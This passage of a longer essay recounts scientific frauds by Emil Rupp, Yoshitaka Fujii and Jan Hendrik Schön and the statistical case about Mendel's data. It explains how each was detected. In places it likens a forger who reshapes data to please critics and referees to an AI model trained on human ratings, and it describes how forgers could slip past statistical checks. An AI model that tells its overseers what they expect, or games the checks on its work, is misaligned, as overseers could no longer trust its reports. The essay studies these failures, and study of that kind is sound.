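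Einstein let the paper go ahead. He had already presented it to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 21 October and had written the abstract himself, stating that both experiments agreed fully with the wave theory (Einstein 1926, *Presenting Rupp 1926b to the Prussian Academy of Sciences*). The published paper still used the accidental mirror rotation to explain the 15.2 cm.

### Straub and the "Einstein requirement"

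The collaboration established Rupp's reputation. He moved to Göttingen in 1926 and then to the Berlin research laboratory of AEG, a large electrical company. When Werner Heisenberg lectured on quantum theory in Chicago in 1929, he included "The Experiment of Einstein and Rupp" among seven important experiments.

At the University of Munich, the leading centre for canal-ray research, doctoral student Harald Straub tried to repeat the rotated mirror experiment and published his results in 1930. With hydrogen at rest, he saw fringes at path differences up to 4.1 cm, slightly better than the accepted limit, so his optical equipment was good. With a moving hydrogen beam, he saw none at any mirror position, even when he reduced the path difference to 2 mm. Straub measured the speeds of the atoms and found that they varied too much for the experiment to work.

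Straub's failed replication did not settle the matter, because Rupp could dismiss him as a clumsy student with poor equipment. Rupp also sent photographs of fringes to influential physicists. One recipient found them "so pretty that one can hardly doubt" the claim. They also convinced Rudolf Ladenburg, who had seen no fringes when he visited Rupp's laboratory. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate who had recently published a paper with Rupp, replied that Straub would have to use exactly the same apparatus under the same conditions. The Munich group measured the photographs it had received and calculated that they could show fringes at a path difference of at most 8 to 10 mm, not the 20 cm that Rupp claimed. Rupp answered that he had sent the group enlargements.

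Straub wrongly thought Einstein's theory required the distance from the lens to the rotating mirror to equal the focal length of the lens, and he accused Rupp of ignoring this "Einstein requirement". Rupp could have pointed out the error. Instead, he persuaded the printers of the *Annalen der Physik* to change the focal length in the proofs of his reply from 14 cm to 64 cm, without telling the journal's editors. The accusation no longer applied, and Straub had to withdraw it. When the change came to light, Rupp blamed a printer's error and insisted that he had always met the requirement.

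He then produced evidence for it. In October he sent Gerlach, who was supervising Straub, new photographs that showed fringes when the setup met the requirement. He wrote that no fringes appeared with a 40 cm lens placed 30 cm from the mirror. In November Einstein told the Munich group that only the focal length of the lens mattered, not its position. Rupp was still using the requirement in January 1931, when he argued that the fringes vanished if he broke it and that this proved they came from moving atoms. He had again reported an effect that was not real but that his overseers believed in, although this time the overseers were his critics.

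Rupp had been seeing Straub's criticisms before publication and changing his paper to meet them. He learned from these objections what to fix, much as an AI model learns from human ratings during training. On 10 October 1930 Straub visited Rupp's laboratory to watch the experiment. Straub had just proposed to Gerlach that they stop warning Rupp and let him publish first, because "then one can nail him splendidly". Straub saw fringes only when a sudden discharge caused a flash in the tube, and at those moments the canal-ray beam disappeared. He concluded that the fringes came from atoms at rest. He returned to Munich without telling Rupp his most important objections.

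Rupp's paper appeared in November. In it he claimed fringes at about 9 cm for hydrogen, and said that they depended on the angle of a glass plate in the interferometer, which he had again found by trial, and had nothing to do with the rotated mirror. This was his third explanation. In 1926 he had credited first his slits and then the accidental rotation of a mirror. Straub could now point out that the third explanation contradicted the second, and describe the flashes. Because Straub had held back his objections until the paper was in print, it was much harder for Rupp to change his account again.

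Even so, Rupp sent the journal another reply in January 1931, with new photographs that appeared to show the beam itself within the fringes. Straub replied that he had nothing to add, and the journal exchange ended there. It damaged Rupp's reputation and probably his chances of a professorship in Danzig, but he stayed at AEG. As late as 1932 von Laue was helping him look for funding, and Einstein suggested asking him to do another experiment.

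### The missing accelerator

Rupp's career ended over a different subject. In 1934 he reported that he had produced positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, by accelerating protons with 500,000 volts and firing them at lithium. Two AEG colleagues, Arno Brasch and Fritz Lange, knew that he did not have the equipment for this, which would not even have fit in his laboratory. In December they went to the director, Carl Ramsauer, who had recently renewed Rupp's contract because of the positron work. An internal investigation followed, and Rupp admitted that he had invented most of the paper.

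Ramsauer dismissed him. In 1935 Rupp retracted five papers published in 1934, with a doctor's statement that he had written "fictions" under the influence of "dreamlike states". He maintained that his earlier work was sound, but Ramsauer disagreed in print, singling out the papers on canal rays. The German Physical Society told its members to stop citing Rupp. The American Physical Society's short history *Emil Rupp’s Research, Which Fooled Even Einstein, is Exposed as Fraud* (2023) recounts that German physicists turned his name into a word for questionable work, *geruppt*.

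Brasch and Lange only had to know what was in the laboratory, without repeating the experiment or settling any question about positrons. Someone could have made a similar check in 1926, but Einstein never went to Heidelberg. Philipp Lenard, the head of Rupp's institute there, was an antisemite and a fierce opponent of relativity, and Einstein wrote that he would have come if it had been any other laboratory. Rupp did not tell Lenard about the joint project, and Einstein agreed that this was best. When Lenard found out, he complained in a letter of January 1927 that nobody at the institute had seen the experiments, and that Rupp had dismantled the apparatus against his orders. Lenard had reasons to be hostile, but his account was easy to check with others who worked there.

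### A correct theory with invented evidence

In 1938 H. Billing, another young physicist in the Munich laboratory, finally made the rotated mirror experiment work. Equipment had improved enough to produce beams in which the atoms moved at nearly the same speed. Billing saw hydrogen fringes up to about 1.5 mm, a hundredth of the distance Rupp had claimed. With lenses of each of two focal lengths, he found that the angle of the mirror grew in proportion to the path difference, as Einstein had predicted. The measurements that van Dongen reports compare as follows.

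| Experimenter | Source of light | Largest path difference with fringes |
|---|---|---|
| Rupp, 1926 | Mercury beam | 62 cm (claimed) |
| Rupp, 1926 | Hydrogen beam | 15.2 cm (claimed) |
| Straub, 1930 | Hydrogen at rest | 4.1 cm |
| Straub, 1930 | Hydrogen beam | None, down to 2 mm |
| Straub, 1930 | Mercury beam | 0.7 mm |
| Billing, 1938 | Hydrogen beam | 1.5 mm |

Van Dongen notes in *The interpretation of the Einstein-Rupp experiments* (2007) that Einstein's prediction also agreed with the finished quantum theory, and he finds no sign that the fraud directly held the theory back. Physicists did use the experiments in their thinking. In a letter of April 1927, Niels Bohr used a simplified version of the wire grid to explain Heisenberg's new uncertainty principle to Einstein. Van Dongen discusses the letter in *Communicating the Heisenberg uncertainty relations*.

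Rupp's fraud was harder to expose than Piltdown because later physics agreed with his main conclusion, whereas later fossils contradicted Piltdown's combination of a human skull and an ape's jaw. The evidence of fraud was in Rupp's coherence lengths, which depended on how atoms behave in a beam. He had not tried to match these to what specialists expected, and the implausibly long coherence length was what had attracted Einstein.

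Billing also stated that nobody could have carried out the rotated mirror experiment with the equipment of 1926. An honest experimenter would have had to tell Einstein that it did not work. Only invented or mistaken data could have provided the confirmation Einstein was waiting for, so he could not have told good work from bad by carefully comparing the results with the theory.

### Politics and theoretical bias

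Physics in Germany was politically divided, and the Rupp affair can look like part of that conflict. Einstein and von Laue were prominent liberals in Berlin. Lenard was an early supporter of the Nazis. In 1927 he denounced Rupp's work to Wilhelm Wien, the conservative head of canal-ray research in Munich, and urged Wien to do such experiments himself. Wien later assigned Straub to repeat Rupp's experiments, and van Dongen thinks it quite possible that Lenard prompted the project. Einstein and von Laue might also have ignored the early criticism because they thought it came from political opponents, though there is no evidence for this.

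Politics does not explain what the critics wrote. Straub's papers separated Einstein's theory from Rupp's data and treated the theory as correct. Straub's laboratory confirmed the theory in 1938, under Nazi rule. Gerlach, who led the later campaign against Rupp, did not fit the political division, and Atkinson was not part of the German physics community. In 1936 von Laue, an opponent of the Nazis, called Rupp's experiments a "swindle" and began to doubt Einstein's analysis too. At a meeting in Halle, Rudolf Tomaschek, a supporter of the movement for an "Aryan" physics, defended it against him.

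Van Dongen instead attributes Einstein's leniency to his confidence in his own theory. By May 1926 Einstein was sure his analysis was right, and he pressed Rupp until the data agreed with it. He then saw no need to look further, even after he realised that the original coherence lengths made no sense. In 1915, when he and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, they had likewise stopped looking for errors once they had the value Einstein expected, which was wrong. By the mid-1920s he was also moving away from experiment towards mathematics, and he had no practical experience with canal rays.

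Wishful thinking doesn't fully explain why Einstein believed Rupp. The wave result was awkward for Einstein's own hypothesis of light packets, and he was more attached to that hypothesis than to his analysis of the mirror. He also assumed that Rupp was reporting real measurements, so the shifting grid sizes and misplaced zeros would have looked like carelessness rather than fraud. Because Rupp's results improved with each correction, Einstein could easily have mistaken him for a careless experimenter who was learning.

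When von Laue raised the experiments again in 1936, Einstein defended his theory without mentioning Rupp. He now wrote that it had never needed "any confirmation by experiment".

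## Mendel's peas and Fujii's drug trials: data that fit too well

Einstein objected to Rupp's numbers while they disagreed with the theory and stopped objecting once they agreed. He does not seem to have considered that they might agree too closely. Real counts and measurements vary by chance even when a theory is right, and statisticians can calculate how much variation to expect. Results that are repeatedly closer to the prediction than would be likely by chance are suspicious, even if the prediction is true.

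In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the pea data of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, fit his theory too well. Starting in 2000, anaesthetists made a similar argument about the data of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese colleague who had invented most of his drug trials.

### How close is too close

Suppose a theory predicts that a cross will produce three purple-flowered plants for every white one. Among 600 plants, the expected number of purple ones is 450, with a standard deviation of

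√(600 × ¾ × ¼) ≈ 10.6 plants.

About two thirds of such experiments will come within 10 plants of 450, and about 19% will come within two. A single count of 451 is therefore unremarkable, but the chance that ten experiments in a row come within two plants is about one in 20 million.

The *chi-square* statistic puts experiments of different sizes on the same scale. It is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over all categories. For 452 purple plants and 148 white ones, where the expected counts are 450 and 150, this gives 4/450 + 4/150, or about 0.04. Counts one standard deviation from expectation give 1, which is also the average if the theory is right.

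Chi-square values from separate experiments can be added. Their expected sum equals the total number of *degrees of freedom*, which for each experiment is the number of category counts that can still vary once the number of observations is fixed (one for two categories, three for four). Researchers mostly use chi-square to find sums that are too large, which suggest that a theory is wrong, but Fisher was interested in a sum that was too small.

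### Fisher's analysis of Mendel

Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), grew peas for about eight years and published his results in 1866. He proposed that a plant carries two factors for each trait and passes one to each offspring. When he let hybrids pollinate themselves, about three quarters of the offspring showed the dominant form of the trait and a quarter showed the other. In his first experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. The expected number of round seeds was 5,493, so his count was off by 19, about half a standard deviation.

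The zoologist Raphael Weldon noticed in 1901 that nearly all of Mendel's results were this close. He wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man" (Radick, *Mendel the fraud?*, 2022). In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), Fisher, a leading geneticist who accepted Mendel's laws, went through all of Mendel's data, with the following results.

| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Mendel's chi-square | Chance of a worse fit |
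|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.9987 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.3 | 0.95 |
| Seeds from individual plants | 20 | 12.5 | 0.90 |
| Total | 84 | 41.6 | 0.99993 |

Only the fourth group is very striking on its own, but the total is half the expected value. If Mendel's theory was right and he reported everything he counted, he had about 7 chances in 100,000 of getting a fit this close. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the chance at about 2 in 100,000.

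Fisher also found that some of the data fitted a wrong prediction. Mendel's theory predicted that, among plants with a dominant trait, hybrids would outnumber true-breeding plants two to one. To test a plant, he grew ten of its offspring and classed it as a hybrid if any of them showed the other form of the trait. But each offspring of a hybrid has a three-quarters chance of showing the dominant form, so all ten will do so with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, and Mendel would have misclassified these hybrids as true-breeding. Among 600 plants he should have counted about 222 true-breeding ones, but he reported 201, almost exactly the 200 expected if the test misclassified no plants.

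Fisher calculated that a deviation this lucky would happen once in 29 trials. In the three-trait experiment, where he assumed that Mendel again grew ten offspring, the odds of such a deviation were one in 444. Rupp's data had a similar flaw, because his mirror turned in the direction Einstein had mistakenly drawn.

Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". He did not blame Mendel, and suggested as one possibility that Mendel "was deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected". On this account, the assistant adjusted the counts to please Mendel, who oversaw the work. Fisher had no direct evidence that such an assistant existed.

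The paper caused little public argument for almost thirty years. Radick writes that teachers used Mendel's numbers to show students how a chi-square test works. Western geneticists also had a political reason not to raise doubts about Mendel from 1948, when the Soviet Union was promoting Trofim Lysenko's rejection of Mendelian genetics. They began to discuss the problem openly in the 1960s, around the centenary of Mendel's work.

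### Innocent explanations

Fisher had proposed a gentler explanation as a student in 1911. Some peas are hard to classify, and Mendel may have unconsciously counted the doubtful ones in favour of his theory. By 1936 Fisher thought this could explain some of the seed counts but not the tests on whole plants or on egg and pollen cells, which included the closest fit.

The pea geneticist Norman Weeden has since revived the idea. According to *Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022), he found the fit most suspicious for the traits he considered hardest to classify. He also checked counts that other geneticists had published since 1927 and found that peas do not naturally produce unusually regular ratios.

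Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated experiments that fit his theory badly and reported only the better result. In their model, he repeats an experiment whenever a worse fit would arise by chance less than about 20% of the time. Data selected this way would fit at least as well as Mendel's about a third of the time, so his results would no longer be surprising. Every count reported in this model is genuine, but leaving out the worse results makes the data look too good.

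Mendel repeated the experiment that deviated most from his prediction, but he published both results (60 to 40, then 65 to 35). The model also treats the data as 84 separate experiments, although many of the comparisons come from the same plants. Mendel could not have repeated one part of the three-trait experiment without growing the rest again.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) give the strongest recent defence of Mendel in *Mendel's pea crosses*. They point out that Mendel openly left out some small experiments and said that such experiments could deviate considerably from the expected ratios. They also have a good answer to Fisher's odds of one in 444. The trait was seed-coat colour, which a breeder can predict from the pigment in a seedling's leaf joints. Mendel could have checked far more than ten seedlings per plant without growing them to maturity, and would then have misclassified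 very few hybrids.

Ellis and colleagues' answer to the main charge is less convincing. Mendel described four plants with extreme results, such as one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. Counting these plants separately raises the total chi-square from 48.9, in an earlier analysis without them, to between 86 and 91, against an expected 88. But Mendel chose these four as the extremes among about 500 plants, and by the usual formula they contribute about 41, nearly the whole increase. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this objection and also try leaving out all the individual plants. They then find no significant departure from the expected spread of values, but Fisher's total without the individual plants was only 29.1, against an expected 64.

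Geneticists therefore still disagree about whether there is anything to explain. According to Radick, the consensus is that the data are improbably good but do not prove fraud. Weeden told Discover (*Did Gregor Mendel Fabricate His Gene Data?*) that he does not think Mendel fabricated data, though he sees some evidence of unconscious bias. Fisher's calculation cannot distinguish between an assistant inventing counts, biased sorting and selective reporting, since all three would bring the counts closer to the prediction.

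Mendel's laws were right in any case. In 1949 the biologist Julian Huxley combined Mendel's counts of seed colour with those of seven later investigators, more than 200,000 seeds in all, and got a ratio of 3.003 to 1. Because the laws are right, repeating the experiments cannot show whether Mendel reported his own counts honestly.

### Fujii's "incredibly nice" data

Fujii specialised in preventing nausea and vomiting after surgery, and many of his trials tested granisetron, an anti-nausea drug. Other researchers also found that it worked, but Fujii reported much larger effects. In *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii* (2012), Christian Apfel, an anaesthetist who studied the same problem, told Retraction Watch that in Fujii's studies the drug was on average three times as effective as any other. Implausibly large effects were also a warning sign in the work of the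 psychologist Diederik Stapel.

In an April 2000 letter to *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues called Fujii's results "incredibly nice". They had looked at headaches, a common side effect, in 21 of his trials. Tramèr (2013) explains the reasoning in *The Fujii story*. Even if every patient has the same risk of a headache, the number of headaches should vary from one group to another. If the risk is 10% and each group has 30 patients, the average is three, but about one group in five will have one or none. The headache counts in Fujii's groups were too similar to be likely by chance.

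The letter said that some "underlying influence" must have caused this, but did not accuse Fujii of fraud. Tramèr, who edited the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*, says that editors and reviewers at several journals had not wanted an open accusation. The journal that ran the letter printed a reply from Fujii, which satisfied nobody, and closed the matter.

In 2001 the same group showed that Fujii's trials, which made up about two thirds of all granisetron trials, reported larger benefits than other researchers' trials did. An accompanying editorial suggested that his patients might have started with a different risk of vomiting. Apfel also wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, and received either no reply or a brief acknowledgement.

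Many specialists privately stopped trusting Fujii. When an international panel met in 2002 to write guidelines on nausea after surgery, he had published almost 70 trials on the subject as first author, with more than 7,200 patients. The panel left out all of these trials without saying why, and nobody asked. For the next edition, it also ignored ramosetron, a newer drug, because only Fujii had tested it.

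Anaesthesia journals gradually stopped publishing Fujii, but he moved to journals of surgery, gynaecology and other fields, whose editors probably had not heard of the doubts. Other researchers kept using his data. In 2006 John Carlisle, the anaesthetist who later found so much false data in submissions to *Anaesthesia*, co-wrote a review that included 69 of Fujii's papers. As late as 2012, two researchers justified including 14 of Fujii's trials partly by noting that no journal had retracted them.

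### Carlisle's test

Carlisle returned to Fujii's work in 2012 and analysed 168 of the trials. He looked at the *baseline figures*, which describe patients before treatment and include age, weight and height.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so any difference between the groups at the start is also due to chance. Suppose each group has 30 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 12 years. The difference between the two average ages then has a standard deviation of

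12 × √(2/30) ≈ 3.1 years.

The averages will be within half a year of each other in about one trial in eight. The chance of this happening in five trials in a row is about one in 29,000.

For each baseline figure, Carlisle could calculate a *p value*, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. If allocation is truly random, all p values are equally likely, so about a tenth should fall between 0 and 0.1 and another tenth between 0.9 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the groups are too alike, and too many near 0 that they are too different (Retraction Watch, 2017). Combining the p values across a trial, and then across many trials, can reveal patterns that don't show in a single table.

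Someone who invents a trial has to make up a baseline table, but readers have little interest in it. Reviewers mainly check that the groups are comparable, so close averages look like a sign of good work. To imitate chance, the forger would have to make some groups noticeably different in the right proportion of trials. Fisher observed in 1936 that most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations. Fujii also wrote so many papers that even a small departure from randomness in each would add up. Each reviewer saw only one or a few of his tables, while Carlisle had 168 trials to compare.

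Carlisle (2012) concluded that the figures in Fujii's trials were too unusual to have come from random sampling, and that researchers should leave the trials out when combining evidence. His first method exaggerated the problem somewhat, partly because it handled rounded averages badly. A later analysis corrected this by simulating random allocation on a computer, and counted how many of 158 Fujii trials had improbable baseline figures.

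| Probability below | Expected by chance | First method | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 117 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 86 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56 | 30 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 24 | 12 |

The correction halved the number of the most extreme results, but there were still thousands of times more of them than chance would produce.

### The inquiry

Carlisle's analysis and a university inquiry both contributed to Fujii's downfall. In 2011 Fujii submitted a paper to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, whose editors thought some of the data implausible and contacted his department at Toho University. The university found that the study had no ethics approval and could not establish that it had taken place. It dismissed him in February 2012, shortly before Carlisle's paper appeared.

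In April, 23 journal editors asked the institutions named in Fujii's papers to check them. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists looked for raw data, laboratory notebooks and patient records, and interviewed Fujii and his co-authors. It concluded that he had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011, as Dyer reported in *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (2012). The society examined 212 papers, found only three valid and could not decide about 37, according to Neatorama's *Japanese Doctor Fabricated 172 Science Papers* (2012). It judged 126 of the randomised trials "totally fabricated". The society said it was as if someone had sat at a desk and written "a novel about a research idea", as quoted in Akst's *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*.

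Journals had retracted 183 of the papers by 2013. This is more than the society judged to be fabricated, because the institutions also reported papers with missing data or no evidence of ethics approval. The University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that some experiments had taken place, but Fujii supplied too little data to show that he had done them as described.

### False alarms and missed frauds

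In 2017 Carlisle applied his method to 5,087 trials from eight journals, using a threshold of one in 10,000. It flagged 82 of the 5,015 trials that journals had not retracted, or 1.6%. It would have flagged about one by chance alone. Some of the rest of the 82 may be undetected frauds, so nobody knows the exact rate of false alarms, but honest trials can fail the test for several reasons.

One is a mistake in a table. Authors sometimes report the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average, but label it the standard deviation, which describes how much patients vary and is much larger. In the earlier example, the standard error of each group's average age is 2.2 years. If the table gives 2.2 as the standard deviation instead of 12, an ordinary difference of three years between the groups appears to have a probability of less than one in a million.

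Treating correlated measurements as independent can also make a close match between groups look less likely than it is. Taller people tend to be heavier, so two groups that happen to match closely in height will probably match in weight too. If each match has a probability of 5%, multiplying the two gives 0.25%, although the true figure could be close to 5%. Some trials also deliberately balance the groups by age or sex, which makes them more alike than simple random allocation would.

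The test also misses most bad trials. Of the 72 retracted trials in the survey, it flagged only eight, seven of them by Fujii. Some of these trials may have had genuine baseline figures, because journals retract papers for many reasons. But the test has little to detect when a forger invents only one or two trials, or keeps real patients' baseline figures and changes only the results.

A forger who knows about the test can also pass it by having a computer draw the ages and weights of imaginary patients at random, so that the groups differ about as much as real ones. Investigators can then look for other flaws, such as an unrealistic relationship between height and weight, or repeated noise like that in the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's graphs. But once a check becomes routine, careful forgers will prepare for it. Patient records and ethics approvals are harder to fake because other people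 keep copies of them.

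## Jan Hendrik Schön, 1998 to 2002: physics results generated from the expected equations

Between 2000 and 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, reported a series of discoveries about electronics made from carbon-based materials, and some physicists expected him to win a Nobel Prize. He had invented much of the evidence, in part by plotting the equations that real measurements should have followed. Fujii's investigators could ask hospitals and co-authors for records of his trials, but Schön took nearly all his measurements alone and deleted the data, so nobody had anything to compare with his papers.

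Much of the detail about Schön's methods comes from *Plastic Fantastic* (2009) by the science journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich, who drew on interviews with 125 scientists and editors and on unpublished letters and drafts. The historian David Kaiser, who reviewed the book for *American Scientist* (2009), admired the research but complained that the notes cite almost only published material. Parts of her account are therefore hard to check.

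### What Schön claimed, and who wanted it

Most of his claims depended on the *field-effect transistor*, a device in which a thin insulating layer separates a crystal from a metal electrode, the gate. A voltage on the gate repels charges of the same sign in the crystal and leaves an excess of the opposite charge at the crystal's surface, where a current can flow. The higher the voltage, the more charge collects. As Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) explains, Schön seemed able to use this effect to give materials charge that chemists could not add by other means.

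Schön reported that crystals of carbon-based molecules, which normally conduct poorly, could work as transistors and lasers. He also claimed that some of them became superconductors, which have no electrical resistance, with enough charge at the surface. In 2001 he reported superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene and a transistor whose working part was a single molecule. The journal *Science* included his work in its "breakthrough of the year".

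Physicists found these effects plausible. *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (Goodstein, 2002) reports that others had hoped to see them too, but their insulating layers broke down before the electric field was strong enough. Schön said he could make much tougher layers of aluminium oxide, so colleagues who already expected the physics to work at high fields only had to accept that he had made a better insulator.

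His managers had other reasons to welcome the results. Bell Labs was famous for inventions such as the transistor, but its parent company, Lucent Technologies, was in financial trouble after the dot-com crash. Kaiser, summarising Reich, writes that the physical research laboratory lost half its staff between 1997 and 2001, and that Schön had three managers within a few months in 2001. Lucent's chief executive promoted his work to investors. Managers told other scientists to stop asking for expensive equipment and be more like Schön, who produced spectacular results cheaply.

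### Papers written backwards

Reich traces the fraud to the University of Konstanz, where Schön took his doctorate. According to Garisto's *September 2002* (2022), Reich found that he had begun smoothing his data there to match accepted values. Colleagues from that time remembered him as honest and careful.

At Bell Labs, Schön first tried to make transistors from crystals of an organic compound. He measured the current through them and wrote the readings on scraps of paper that he later threw away. The results were disappointing, so he altered a curve to make the current look much larger, and journal editors became more interested.

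By Reich's account, he went on to write papers backwards. CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), a review of her book, describes him as starting with the conclusions and then producing data to support them, often from equations. Schön knew enough physics to calculate what a working device should do, whereas Rupp had needed Einstein's letters to learn which formulas his numbers should fit.

Kaiser explains that when Schön claimed superconductivity, referees asked whether he had looked for a related effect or measured another quantity, and he could then send back exactly the result they were hoping for. Such a request tests an honest author's claim, because the new measurement may not come out as hoped. Schön learned from it what his evidence lacked, so more thorough refereeing made the published paper more convincing. In an extract in *Lessons from Schon* (2009), Reich writes that fraud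 turned journals' review processes "into opportunities for additional fabrication".

Schön also changed his account of his own background. Reich, quoted in Fischer's *Fakethrough* (2024), found that in 2001 he added to his short biography an old student project on sputtering, the technique he used to lay down the oxide. He told another physicist that he had spent his doctoral years sputtering, although he had mostly studied how materials emit light.

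Sarachik (2009) notes in *Plastic Fantastic*, another review of the book, that some of Schön's devices required voltages that would have destroyed them, or electric fields that reached further than the laws of electricity allow. Schön had worked out what physicists expected to see if the devices worked, but not whether they could work. Rupp had made a similar mistake when he claimed impossibly long coherence lengths.

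### What happened to the doubts

Referees noticed problems. The science writer Philip Ball, drawing on Reich's book, reports that they often opened with a glowing recommendation and then mentioned serious questions casually, and that editors did not realise how much the questions mattered. Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch superconductivity specialist, told Salon (*Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”*, 2002) that he had objected to one of Schön's papers as a referee, but the journal published it anyway. He also said that a referee in a new field tends to give authors the benefit of the doubt.

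Editors at both *Nature* and *Science* wanted more papers in materials science and nanotechnology. Reich obtained correspondence about 17 of Schön's submissions, and Kaiser reports that editors often put them through fewer rounds of review than usual. His papers in *Science* appeared more than 25% faster than the journal's average, and its editors accepted at least one after a single referee's report, against their own written policy. Karl Ziemelis, an editor at *Nature*, disputed the charge of leniency in *For whom the Bell tolls?* (Farrar, 2002), saying that the papers had gone through the same rigorous review as any others and that no referee had reported a problem serious enough to stop publication.

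In December 2001 Paul Solomon and colleagues at IBM wrote to *Nature* to question the reasoning in one of Schön's papers. The journal replied that it did not disagree, and that a reviewer had already raised similar points and made Schön tone down his interpretation. But it had published the paper on the strength of the data, which the reviewers had taken on trust, and it declined to print the letter.

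Robert Laughlin, a Nobel laureate at Stanford who had once worked at Bell Labs, went much further and repeatedly said the results had to be fraudulent. According to CERN Courier, his opinion "didn't count because he was known to be too sceptical". If a critic objects to every surprising result, his objection gives little information about any particular one, but colleagues could still have examined his reasons. Laughlin asked why nobody at Bell Labs had investigated the unexplained mechanism behind the results, and told Farrar that the laboratory of earlier years would have gone at the problem "like a swarm of bees".

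Kaiser writes that the first serious inquiry began when a specialist saw that some of Schön's data followed a bell-shaped curve perfectly. Fisher had found similarly excessive agreement in Mendel's counts. Cherry Murray, who directed physical research at Bell Labs, said that managers learned of some problems in autumn 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping (*Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, Physics Today, 2002). Einstein had probably also put Rupp's misplaced zeros down to carelessness.

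### Why failed replications did not expose him

Salon estimated that about 100 groups were working on Schön's results and that trying to reproduce them cost tens of millions of dollars. None of the groups reproduced his main findings, but for two years this did him little harm.

One reason is that experiments of this kind often fail even when the claim is true. Goodstein explains that results depended heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample, so physicists did not treat a failure as proof of anything. A draft paper Schön circulated suggested that his oxide layers typically broke down at 23 million volts per centimetre, while superconductivity might need as much as 80 million. A reader who believed these numbers would expect most samples to fail. Schön also admitted to colleagues that he did not always succeed.

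Suppose his results had been real, but a good laboratory had only a 5% chance of reproducing one of them within a year. Ten laboratories would then all fail about 60% of the time, so ten failures would hardly count against him. A hundred independent failures would be strong evidence against him, because the chance of that would be only about 0.6%. But the failures had long gone unreported, as Farrar notes, so each group knew mostly about its own. The failures also may not have seemed independent, since every laboratory might have lacked the same trick for making the oxide, and then later failures would add little evidence to the first.

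Schön's sputtering machine made it easy to believe that he had a secret technique. He had begun coating the crystals at his old laboratory in Konstanz while waiting for an American visa, and kept going back because, he said, he was used to the equipment. The machine was ordinary, but only Schön seemed able to produce such layers with it. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Schön had "magic hands". Robert Dynes, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, told Peter Weiss of *Science News*, "I thought they had a secret they weren't divulging."

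The distance also gave Schön a reason not to show anyone his work. Ball writes that when colleagues asked to look at Schön's devices under a microscope, he kept "forgetting" to bring them back from Germany until the colleagues stopped asking. Nobody insisted on seeing a device work. John Singleton at Oxford tried to get a device to test but never received one.

Many of those who failed to reproduce Schön's results blamed themselves. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University who tried to reproduce the superconducting plastic, told Garisto that after a few months he began to wonder whether his own inexperience was to blame. Junior researchers suffered most. Claire Colin spent two years in Paris, her first real experience of research, trying to recreate and build on Schön's claims. "It was two years I could not use for my CV", she told Reich, as quoted by Fischer.

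Occasional partial successes also kept researchers hopeful. Ramirez's group managed to reduce the resistance of a crystal of carbon-60, a molecule shaped like a football, in a device like Schön's. As late as July 2002, Physics Today wrote that the group seemed to be making progress towards getting the crystal to superconduct.

### The same noise in different experiments

In spring 2002 the physicists Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo were trying to patent a gentle way of attaching electrical contacts to organic molecules. They turned to one of Schön's papers to show that their method was new, and found duplicated data. Researchers at Bell Labs then told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of his graphs, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, looked alike.

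Each graph showed the current through a transistor made from a single layer of molecules. In one transistor the layer was pure, and in the other Schön had supposedly diluted it with molecules that do not conduct. The two curves could reasonably have had the same general shape, but they also had the same small wiggles at both ends, where the readings should have varied at random.

Noise of this kind doesn't repeat. If a curve has 20 points, and each is equally likely to lie above or below the underlying trend, a second measurement will show the same pattern of highs and lows about one time in a million. It is even less likely to match the size of each deviation.

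Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction. A mix-up could explain why one graph appeared twice. Paul McEuen, a physicist at Cornell University, then enlarged and compared other graphs and found a third match in an older paper about crystals of the compound pentacene. This curve differed from the others at low voltage but had the same noise at high voltage, which sending a journal the wrong file could not easily explain.

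Leo Kouwenhoven, a physicist at Delft, told his university's newspaper that on 10 May he received an email about McEuen's discovery titled "It is all over for Hendrik. Take a look" (Delta's *Finally, We've Caught Hendrik*). McEuen and Sohn found two further sets of matching curves. The suspect figures came from six papers, and Schön was the only author common to all six.

Readers looked at the shape of a curve to see whether the device worked, and ignored the noise. A referee could not have found the duplicates in a single manuscript, and Klapwijk pointed out that journals had not necessarily sent the different papers to the same people. Schön produced about one paper every eight days in 2001, which gave him more chances to reuse a curve and gave McEuen more graphs to compare. A more careful forger could have used a computer to add new random noise to each curve.

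### The Beasley report

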